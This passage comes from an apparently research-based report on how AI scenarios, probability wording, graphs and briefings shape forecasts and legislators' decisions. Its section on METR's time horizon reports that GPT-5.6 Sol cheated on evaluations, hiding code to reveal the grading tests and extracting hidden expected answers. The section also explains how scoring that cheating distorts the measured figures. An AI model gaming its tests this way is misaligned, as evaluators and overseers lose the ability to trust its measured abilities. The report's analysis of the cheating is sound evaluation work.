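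Goodwin and colleagues asked students how sure they were of a narrow range that the researchers had fixed, whereas Schoemaker had asked participants to set their own range. After reading about the supplier, the students could perhaps have named a much lower worst case and still have felt sure of their main forecast. The experiment is strong evidence that scenarios did not make people less sure of a forecast, but weaker evidence about the extremes they could imagine.

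### Why the forecasts got worse

People who forecast from a graph tend to give too much weight to the latest figure. The students without scenarios did this, and the scenarios made it worse. According to the researchers' statistical model, when last week's demand for a steady product was 20 units below average, that lowered forecasts by about 21 units without scenarios and about 30 with them.

Goodwin and colleagues infer from the pattern of forecasts that students concentrated on whichever scenario matched the latest demand figure and discounted the other. Students would take the supplier dispute seriously if demand had just fallen, and believe the praise for the phone if it had risen. This inference is less certain than the forecast errors themselves.

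The larger errors also led to worse decisions. With factory capacity limited to 750 units, students without scenarios would have sold an average of 665 units under their production plans, compared with 628 and 643 for the two scenario groups. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and kept the rest of their reasoning, the groups no longer differed significantly.

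Yet the two groups of students rated the scenarios' usefulness for making forecasts at 4.38 and 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. An organiser who asks legislators whether a scenario briefing was helpful could get similarly high ratings for one that had made their judgement worse.

*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, a 2020 conference slide deck by the same three researchers (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin), lists "Scenarios reduce overconfidence" among this experiment's findings. The published paper gives the figures and concludes that scenarios did not reduce overconfidence, so the slide is probably a mistake.

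### The effect of a second, opposing scenario

People can also use a scenario to ask what would happen if it came true. The answer should not depend on whether someone has also described a different future. If the supplier dispute leads to a shortage of parts, a favourable review in another scenario does not ease the shortage.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming either a best case or a worst case. Participants who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, and were more confident in them.

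A legislator who reads Take-Off alongside Slow Burn might therefore expect more upheaval from Take-Off, and less from Slow Burn, than if she had read either alone. If she used the two as the ends of her range, the range would be wider, which might be an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. But she would also be surer of what each future would bring, and a minister using the scenarios to size a retraining scheme needs to know how much job losses could vary within each one.

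### Transport planners and executives

Phadnis and colleagues studied people much more like senior policymakers. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on ports, railways and roads for the next 30 years. The participants, whom the agencies chose for their knowledge of the region, included government planners, heads of haulage and consulting firms, and transport executives from large companies.

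The researchers grouped participants by type of employer, then randomly assigned each person to one of three or four scenarios. Participants read their scenario beforehand and spent the morning discussing it with others who had the same one. In the afternoon, everyone watched videos of all the scenarios and compared results. Participants gave their recommendations before reading anything, after the morning session, and at the end of the day.

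At a workshop at an ocean port, participants said whether the agency should make each of 15 investments and how sure they were. Their average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 before they read any scenario to 0.814 at the end, on a scale where 1 means certain. They changed their recommendation, their confidence or both in 198 of 285 cases, but the increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out. The result was similar at a state transport department's workshop, where participants were "highly certain" of 158 of 343 recommendations beforehand and 157 afterwards.

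After the morning session, participants' views tended to shift in line with the scenario they had received. When participants at the port changed their view of an investment that looked useful in their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time. When it looked wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time. Because scenarios were randomly assigned, this is fairly good evidence that the scenario mattered. However, each group's own votes determined which investments counted as useful or wasteful in its scenario, so the same people supplied both the classifications and the changes in view.

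A legislator who reads only Take-Off may likewise come to prefer the laws that suit it. But scenarios are less likely to change the mind of someone who is already certain. Participants at the port changed 71% of all their judgements after the morning session, but only 37% of those they had been certain about.

The most promising effect came from the third workshop, at a federal agency. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose between four ways of spending money, from committing to specific projects to setting aside funds and deciding on the projects later. They chose the least flexible option 229 times out of 351 (65%) before the workshop and 176 times (50%) after it. They chose a more flexible option 43 times before and 81 times after, and the most flexible option 26 times before and 40 times after.

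This is the change that supporters of robust policy want, but Phadnis and colleagues can't be sure that the scenarios caused it. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice for real planning. A day of talking to other experts might have had the same effect without scenarios. The questionnaire also pointed out how flexible each option was, which may have suggested that flexibility was desirable. The 351 choices came from only 27 people, so a test that treats the choices as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

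Meissner and Wulf (2013) did use a control group in their experiment with graduate management students. Scenario planning made the students less easily swayed by how a question was worded, and they rated their own decisions as better. Their ratings are weak evidence that the decisions improved, since the Turkish students also thought well of scenarios that had made their forecasts worse.

### Using one bias against another

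Schoemaker suggested that scenarios widen people's ranges by exploiting the conjunction fallacy. People who had dismissed an outcome take it more seriously after reading a story that leads to it, and extend their ranges to include it. If he was right, a set of scenarios is useful because of the same vividness that makes a single story misleading.

Later evidence has not supported this explanation. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) note in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that neither the transport workshops nor their own similar experiment reproduced the effect. Schoemaker objected that the later studies differed from his in important ways. In a reply with the same title, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) agreed that the transport workshops had used a different method, but argued that a general effect of writing stories should appear under other methods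 too. They also accepted that no single experiment, including their own, could settle the question.

Newer research on forecasting is hardly more encouraging. Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2023), in *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, reviewed studies that gave scenarios to forecasters and found mixed benefits. Scenarios could lead people to underestimate uncertainty, but also made them more willing to accept a computer model's forecast. Their own experiment produced broadly similar results.

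### How far this applies to AI

The Turkish experiment is a limited guide to AI because its scenarios contained no information about the coming week's demand, which the researchers had already fixed at an average of 125 units. The scenarios could only distract the students. An AI scenario may tell a legislator something true that she didn't know, for example that progress depends on a supply of data that could run short, so her estimates might improve even though the students' got worse.

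She also has no long, steady series of past figures to rely on, but news about AI could easily affect her the way the latest figure on a graph would. If a committee reads the British scenarios in the week a company releases a startling new model, members may concentrate on Take-Off, while a disappointing release may make Slow Burn seem more realistic. Briefers could reduce this risk by showing several years of results before handing out the scenarios.

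Nobody can yet check a legislator's estimates for AI in 2030, or those of the Harvard audience, but researchers could test scenario sets on shorter-term questions. They might give a scenario set to a randomly chosen half of a group of legislative aides, then ask all the aides for ranges on AI measurements due within a year. Comparing those ranges with the actual measurements would show which half had been too sure.

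The workshops are the best guide to how legislators might react, because the participants were senior, the decisions were real and the planning period was long. But the participants spent a whole day on the exercise, whereas most legislators will spend a few minutes on a summary.

Readers may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable" as foresight units intend. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked some people for extreme values that were still "probable" and others for extreme values that were still "plausible". The two groups gave similar values. A legislator told that every scenario in a set is plausible may therefore think the foresight unit considers them all fairly likely.

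### More direct ways to widen a range

Goodwin and colleagues suggest having two separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios before anyone makes a decision, or appointing a devil's advocate for each scenario, so that people don't ignore the one they find less convincing. They also cite research by Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) in which people who wrote their own scenarios found them more plausible and became less overconfident. However, in the same research, people predicting when they would finish a task preferred their optimistic scenarios and disregarded the pessimistic ones.

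A briefer can also ask different people for the low and high ends of a range. *Effect of Confidence Interval Construction on Judgment Accuracy* describes a 2005 experiment in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked some people for both a low and a high estimate, and others for only one. The range was wider when the low and high estimates came from different people. A committee chair could ask half the members for the earliest date by which AI might do most office work, and the other half for the latest.

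In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran tested a method that makes people consider every possible answer. They divide 100% probability among intervals that cover the whole range of values. This sometimes eliminated the bias towards narrow ranges. For the arrival of an AI capability, a briefer could offer the intervals "before 2030", "2030 to 2034", "2035 to 2044" and "2045 or later, or never". A legislator who had only been thinking about the next few years would have to decide how much probability to give the last two intervals.

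## What legislators understand, and whether they judge like other people

A legislator may spread her probability sensibly across several dates and still misunderstand the briefing. She might mistake a story for a forecast, take "very likely" to mean something weaker than the author intended, read a graph backwards, or treat a software test as a statement about jobs. Researchers have studied some of these mistakes closely, but mostly in students, officials and the public.

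### Forecast or science fiction

Chinese readers were discussing *AI 2027* within a day or two of its release in April 2025, and they disagreed about what kind of document it was. A post on the social network Weibo presented it as a serious projection based on current trends. A blogger on Juejin called it science fiction in his headline. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, some users dismissed it as half science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Another user took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been accurate.

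These were a few online posts, and the Juejin headline may not show what its writer believed. Calling the story fiction made it easier to mention Chinese spying and Taiwan on a Chinese website.

Many readers also saw an altered version. An article on two large news platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, included a timeline that omitted every event involving China. One blog included only the race ending, and one video included only the slowdown ending. Several posts gave the document's length as 76 pages instead of 71, which suggests their writers were copying from one another.

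Legislators elsewhere don't face Chinese censorship, but they rely on summaries. An aide who drops one ending to save space makes a story with two outcomes look like a prediction. Scenario writers can guard against this by saying in the summary's first sentence that the story is one possibility and how likely they think its ending is.

### What readers make of "very likely"

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Members of the public read eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

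This could change a vote. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. Suppose a report uses the phrase the same way to describe a sudden acceleration in AI, but a legislator takes it to mean about 20%. She would vote for the $1 billion programme that is worth its cost only if the chance is above 10%, even though the chance given in the report is too low to justify it. If the report had called the acceleration very likely, she would have underestimated the danger instead.

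Some participants saw a number next to each phrase, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)", while the others had only the IPCC's table of definitions. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does when they saw words alone, and 40% did when they also saw numbers. The numbers also reduced the differences between languages, but most people still gave a different estimate with the correct range in front of them. One of the researchers thought that people's own opinions affected how they interpreted what they read.

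Budescu would also redefine the words to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues based new definitions on what Americans said the terms meant in daily life, then checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. A briefer who can't redefine the words could give only the number, though the survey didn't test that.

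### How numbers change decisions

Critics of numerical forecasts also worry that false precision encourages decision-makers to act rashly. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials on two military education programmes and 3,017 members of the public online. In one experiment, people read about proposals such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw the chances in words and others saw them as percentages, with "likely" given as 65%. Everyone then rated their support for acting and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

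The numbers did not make people more willing to act than words did. Among 199 officials who read about the hostage rescue, average support for going ahead was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Members of the public were also less supportive of acting when they read numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, who read about three proposals, support was only 0.10 lower with numbers, a difference that could have been due to chance.

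This counts against the fear that numbers make officials reckless, but it doesn't show that numbers would lead to better AI laws. The officials were considering dangerous operations, so the cautious choice was usually to wait. With the Illinois audits, waiting could be the dangerous choice, because a senator who sees a percentage and asks for more evidence might delay a useful bill.

In a second experiment, people estimated probabilities themselves, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, and the effect was strongest among the worst estimators. A briefer who asks committee members to write down their own probabilities may therefore make some of them too sure. A little practice could help, as *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national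 security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

Numbers cause a different problem when two witnesses disagree. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* (Benjamin and Budescu, 2018), 130 students in New York saw pairs of forecasts of sea-level rise. They rated two precise but conflicting forecasts less favourably than two identical ranges. When the two forecasts were different ranges, the students' own ranges were too narrow. Benjamin and Budescu had predicted this because they expected people to focus on the overlap. If one witness expects AGI between 2028 and 2040 and another expects it between 2035 and 2060, a committee might settle on 2035 to 2040, a narrower range than either witness gave.

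Benjamin and Budescu also cite research in which people who knew little about a subject tended to blame disagreement between experts on incompetence, while better-informed people blamed bias. A legislator who hears 20% from AI forecasting specialists and 8% from superforecasters may decide that neither group knows what it is doing. The briefer should explain why the estimates differ before she reaches that conclusion.

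Precision can also give opponents something to attack. In 2010 a science panel in North Carolina projected that the sea would rise 39 inches by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55 inches. Local groups worried about the economic damage campaigned against the projection, and the authorities then banned policies based on it. Benjamin and Budescu blame excessive precision. But the panel had given a wide range, and people with valuable coastal property had a reason to object to almost any projection that showed their property flooding.

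### Graphs that mislead educated readers

*The unseen uncertainties in climate change* (McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti, 2015) reports on interviews of about 50 minutes in which 43 people discussed a well-known IPCC graph. Three were climate experts. The other 40 included Swiss members of parliament, officials, lobbyists, journalists and academics.

The graph has a single line for past temperatures, which splits into several coloured lines for the rest of the century. Each coloured line represents a different emissions scenario, so the gaps between the lines depend on how societies develop and what they choose to do. The shading around each line shows how much climate models differ when given the same emissions.

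The non-experts couldn't distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty without a lot of help. They attributed the spread of the lines to the models, although most understood in general terms how a scenario differs from a model. One Swiss MP thought the graph was for scientists "because nobody else understands it and nobody else has the patience".

People who make this mistake underestimate both how much scientists know and how much political choices matter. A chart of AI futures could easily have the same effect. In *AI 2040*, for example, superintelligence arrives in 2040 if governments make a deal and in 2030 if they don't. A legislator who sees only "2030–2040" on a slide may think the ten-year range reflects experts' uncertainty, when it reflects the effect of a deal. The designer could label one line "no deal" and the other "deal signed in 2029", and show the uncertainty about each date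 separately.

*When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding* (Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues, 2020) tested 110 people from 54 countries who worked on climate for governments or other organisations, along with 33 junior German diplomats. Everyone answered a multiple-choice question about each of two IPCC graphs. On the first graph, where higher values meant more harm from climate change, 76% of the climate group answered correctly. On the second, where lower bars meant more frequent extreme heat, only 41% did, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

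The diplomats did much the same, with 85% and 46%. Across both groups, 41% said that northern Europe, which had the highest bars, would have the most frequent heat extremes. It was the least affected of the regions offered. Participants were very confident in their answers to the second question, so they would have had little reason to ask for help. Only 11% of the people invited to the climate group completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in graphs than most.

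Some common measures of AI progress also fall as progress speeds up. A doubling time of 4.2 months means faster progress than one of seven months, but a bar chart would show it as a decline. A briefer could instead say that the length of task AI can finish doubles 2.9 times a year rather than 1.7 times, so that the larger number means faster progress. The benefit is uncertain, because in newer tests of climate graphs by IWM, a German research institute, matching a graph to readers' expectations had no clear effect. Emphasising one central message did make people more aware of how well they had understood it.

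### What an 11-hour time horizon means

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI model has a predicted 50% chance of success. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on them, and fitted a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is easy to misquote because people naturally assume that the hours are how long the AI worked. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

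Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains this method correctly but also describes the measure as "the longest task that the model can complete". That is misleading, because a model fails about half the tasks at its time horizon and may complete some longer ones.

The 50% is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A government department that wanted to give GPT-5 a two-hour task would have to find out how reliably it could do that particular task.

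Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the human completion times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who already knows the project. In a post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. One model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

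In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR was using to grade it, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

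| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | In eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 1½ |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 9 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | More than 33 |

The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if METR leaves out the four attempts that involved cheating. In the first case, the time horizon must be shorter than these tasks, and in the other two it must be longer. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate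 is so uncertain.

Someone who wants to know whether the model will do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. Doing so may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to complete some of the tasks without cheating. A legislator concerned about cyber attacks might see skilful cheating as a worrying ability in itself. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

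Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates the highest figure into nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Both that article and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explain where the figure came from. But "seven weeks" is easier to remember than the explanation. METR trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours, so a legislator who repeated "seven weeks" would be using a figure far beyond that limit.

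She could safely say, "METR estimated in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance of completing a self-contained software task that takes a skilled person about 11 hours, counting cheating as failure, but METR does not consider that estimate reliable." If that is too long for a speech, she could say that the testers couldn't get a reliable figure because the model cheated so often. She should not say that AI can now work alone for 11 hours or do a day and a half of anyone's job.

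She might reasonably ask for a higher success rate, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR also publishes time horizons at 80%, but it takes them from the same simple curve as the 50% figures. If a model improves on the hardest tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% time horizon can fall. A law triggered by this number might therefore treat an improved model as a weaker one. Measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, far more than METR has.

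### Whether politicians are any different

No published study appears to have measured how well legislators understand AI scenarios. The climate studies included a few members of parliament and many officials, but they tested graphs, not stories about AI. Researchers know somewhat more about how politicians make choices.

In 2018 Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues published *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, which gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common biases. They were more likely to keep investing in a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and more attached to whichever policy was presented as the status quo. The framing of a question also strongly affected the risks they were willing to take.

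A briefer may therefore win more support for audits by describing them as the existing arrangement than as a new proposal. Attachment to the status quo is also a reason to put a review date in a bill, because members may otherwise keep a law after the evidence for it has changed.

The experiment gives no reason to expect politicians to be immune to the biases found in other people. It tested choices rather than comprehension, so it doesn't show that politicians misread "very likely" or a time horizon as the public might. Friedman and colleagues found that officials and the public generally reacted to numbers in similar ways, which gives some support for applying studies of the public to officials. But the officials estimated probabilities much better, so the size of an error in a public survey may be a poor guide to its size in a committee.

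Confidence may matter more in politics than in a survey. Fischer and colleagues cite a study in which national members of parliament who were overconfident about being re-elected took more risks, and evidence that confident people are more persuasive. A member who confidently misreads a graph could mislead colleagues who doubted their own reading.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Overall, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict.

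Over one year, their support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but differed more over what to do about them, so understanding the forecasts better might not have brought their votes much closer together.

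Those figures are now out of date, and they came from local officials, not state or federal legislators. The survey also measured how informed people felt, not what they knew. The climate officials were confident about a graph that most of them had misread, so the 30% who felt adequately informed about AI may have known no more than the rest. A briefer can better judge what a member understands by asking her to explain the main figure in her own words, as she would to a colleague who had missed the meeting.

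## Whether these messages change what legislators believe and do

A legislator who can explain a time horizon perfectly may still vote as she would have without the briefing. Researchers have run few experiments on whether messages about AI affect legislators, and the most direct one measured only their interest, based on whether they clicked.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Their study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), compared emails containing a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or background on the think tank. Each email also emphasised either technological competition or ethics, and the researchers randomly assigned each office one version. Every email invited the office to a webinar that December.

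An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to say that stories worked better. The ethical emails did as well as the competitive ones.

Both percentages are relative to the background email, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to that email. A 34% rise would bring 30 responses per 1,000 offices to about 40, but would bring three to only about four. The response to a follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how legislators treat emails about AI. The researchers invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 took part, just under 2%. A survey takes longer than a click, so engagement with the original emails may well have been higher.

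Clicks and webinar attendance do not show that the stories persuaded legislators, although Schiff and Schiff called the stories "just as persuasive as expert information" in an article for the London School of Economics. A click shows only that somebody in the office wanted to know more, and that person may have been an aide, or a member looking for something to argue with. Someone can also attend a webinar without understanding it, and the emails did not ask anyone to support a bill. The comparison with the background email has another weakness, because that email linked to the think tank's website, which may have been less appealing to click on.

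The stories were not capability scenarios either. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Readers can take in a true story about one man's arrest much more easily than an imagined account of 2027. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond. There have since been 1,134 state AI bills in a single year, so an email about AI is no longer a novelty to legislators.

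### Briefings that changed votes

Information can change what legislators do, at least on a subject few of them have studied. In Zelizer's (2018) study, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, a staff member of one state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators individually on bills about veterans. Zelizer randomly chose which bills the briefings covered, so he could compare legislators' positions on those bills with their positions on the others.

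Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if it was chosen for a briefing. That figure is also relative, so if 10 in 100 would normally have cosponsored, the briefing would have brought in another six. One briefing was critical of its bill because of a drafting flaw, and the legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill. These results are much stronger evidence than a click, although the effect on votes comes from a single bill.

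The briefings had advantages that an email from a think tank lacks. The person giving them worked in the building, for a caucus with members of both parties, and the bills were already waiting for a decision. The information had the most effect when the legislator and the source were similar. It also widened disagreement, because it persuaded only legislators who were already inclined to support a bill.

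Surveys of politicians give conflicting answers about whether evidence can win over the unconvinced. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) surveyed local and state policymakers in the United States. It compared officials who had seen expert evidence with those who had not, and the same officials' views before and after seeing it. Officials changed their positions in response to the evidence, whatever their party and whether the evidence was favourable or unfavourable. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues) found that the published results were almost perfectly reproducible. This makes the analysis more credible, but doesn't show whether officials would react the same way to evidence about AI.

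Danish politicians were more resistant to evidence. *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, by Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), studied motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that protect existing beliefs. The researchers expected politicians to reject unwelcome evidence at first and to read it more accurately as it accumulated. The Living Library's *The role of evidence in politics* reports that 954 politicians took part in the randomised survey experiments. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, explained in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that the politicians did reject such evidence, but seeing more of it made them hold to their beliefs more firmly. Dahlmann and Petersen still think that evidence changes politicians' attitudes eventually, since few can stay credible while denying something unambiguous for years.

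These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Lee measured whether officials changed their positions, while the Danish team measured whether politicians interpreted the evidence correctly. Someone can misread part of a report and still be persuaded by the rest.

A briefing can also raise average support while widening disagreement. Suppose a supporter of AI audits rates them 7 out of 10 and an opponent rates them 3. If a briefing moves each of them up by one point, their average rises from 5 to 6 and they remain four points apart. If it moves only the supporter, by two points, the average still rises to 6, but they end up six points apart. The second outcome resembles what happened with the veterans' bills. A law could still pass in that case if enough members were already leaning towards it.

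Whether a legislator has already taken a position probably matters as well. One who has never taken a position on audits can accept a briefer's evidence without admitting she was wrong, but one who has campaigned against them might have to contradict what she has said in public. If so, briefers have more influence before a subject becomes a party issue than after.

### Warnings and the public

Experiments on the public are larger and more directly about AI's future than experiments on legislators. In most of them, people's feelings about a risk changed more easily than their views on what should be done about it.

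Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people are more willing to act when AI is forecast to arrive sooner. Their survey experiment, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), involved 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The earlier dates generally caused no more concern about job loss than the later ones. Together, the three groups given a date were more concerned than the control group, but no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

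Of the dates tested in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only 2060 significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs by itself. The researchers suggest that readers may have found that date more believable. An advocate who chooses the earliest defensible date to create urgency may therefore fail to create any. Similarly, in three earlier experiments by Zhang, described in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

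People can also change their policy views without feeling more at risk. In a study of 1,041 working-age British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some participants use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more threatened and liked the technology more, yet they supported progressive social policy more strongly. They seem to have been thinking about society rather than their own jobs.

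A more personal story might close the gap between worry and support. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) built an AI system that helped people write a story in which a policy failure disrupted their own lives. In one experiment, 1,007 American adults either used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants, read an expert's story about science funding, or used the system to write about something irrelevant. A second experiment, with 894 adults, used the same three groups for a cyber attack on satellites.

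The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the experts' stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their effect on support for policy was less consistent. They raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations more than the experts' stories did, enough to move a typical person from the middle to about the 71st percentile. For science funding, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 56th percentile, and the personal stories did not clearly raise support more than writing about something irrelevant did.

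Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the subject divides Americans less. But they also measured support differently the second time, with seven sliding scales instead of two questions, so the subject may not explain the whole difference. For science funding, the people whose views changed knew little about the subject, much like the newcomers whose views changed at the Harvard talk.

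Personal stories do not always persuade people, even about a familiar danger. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with 1,654 participants, parents read either a factual climate report or a letter from the future, written as if by their own child or by a stranger. The letters did not increase support for climate policy or willingness to donate to a reforestation charity, and the supposed writer made no difference.

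### Wanting action and taking it

The largest of these experiments, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), also measured what people did. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, he or she predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician said the future was uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. A control group read nothing.

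In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign anything. Like that statement, a briefing based on contrasting scenarios describes good and bad outcomes and the uncertainty about them. It could therefore leave a legislator more convinced that the government should act but less willing to put her name to a particular bill, though nobody has tested this on legislators.

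About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so when they reached the link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not tell which statement the signers had read, so the experiment does not show whether any statement changed the number of signatures. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences. In between, the United States had held a presidential election and the German government had collapsed.

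The statements mostly weakened what people already believed, unlike the evidence in Denmark. The pessimistic version raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists, while the optimistic version lowered it among pessimists. Most people probably had few firm views to defend. Only 24% of the control group knew that chatbots work by prediction, and 30% of all answers to an open question about AI and jobs amounted to "don't know".

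### From voters to legislators

The Danish researchers also gave ordinary voters their test on unwelcome evidence, and the results were largely the same, according to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*. That supports studying the public to learn which mistakes politicians are likely to make, but not how large those mistakes will be.

*Motivated reasoning and policy information* found that politicians resisted attempts to correct their biases more than the public did. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) found that American officials were consistently better informed than the public but no less divided by party over the facts. Legislators may therefore learn less than voters from the same message, and may be more likely to resist it when it corrects them.

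Public opinion also affects legislators directly. State legislators take their priorities from constituents, especially politically active ones in their own party, and from national politicians, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025). A scenario could therefore influence a legislator who never reads it, if enough voters read it and write to her about it, though the petition figures suggest that few of those readers would write.

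### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the law

Democrats and Republicans agreed on much in the follow-up survey, which 129 legislators answered in late 2021 and early 2022. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that said they would be easy to deal with.

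The parties disagreed about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for giving government more AI staff and expertise was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. A briefer could persuade a whole committee that AI might become dangerous by 2030, then lose the support of half its members by proposing permanent state inspectors. Requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products was less divisive, with 45% of legislators in support and no significant difference between the parties.

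With such a low response rate, the survey may over-represent legislators interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The votes that Jacobson and colleagues studied are a useful check on the survey, because a vote has greater consequences for a politician than a survey answer.

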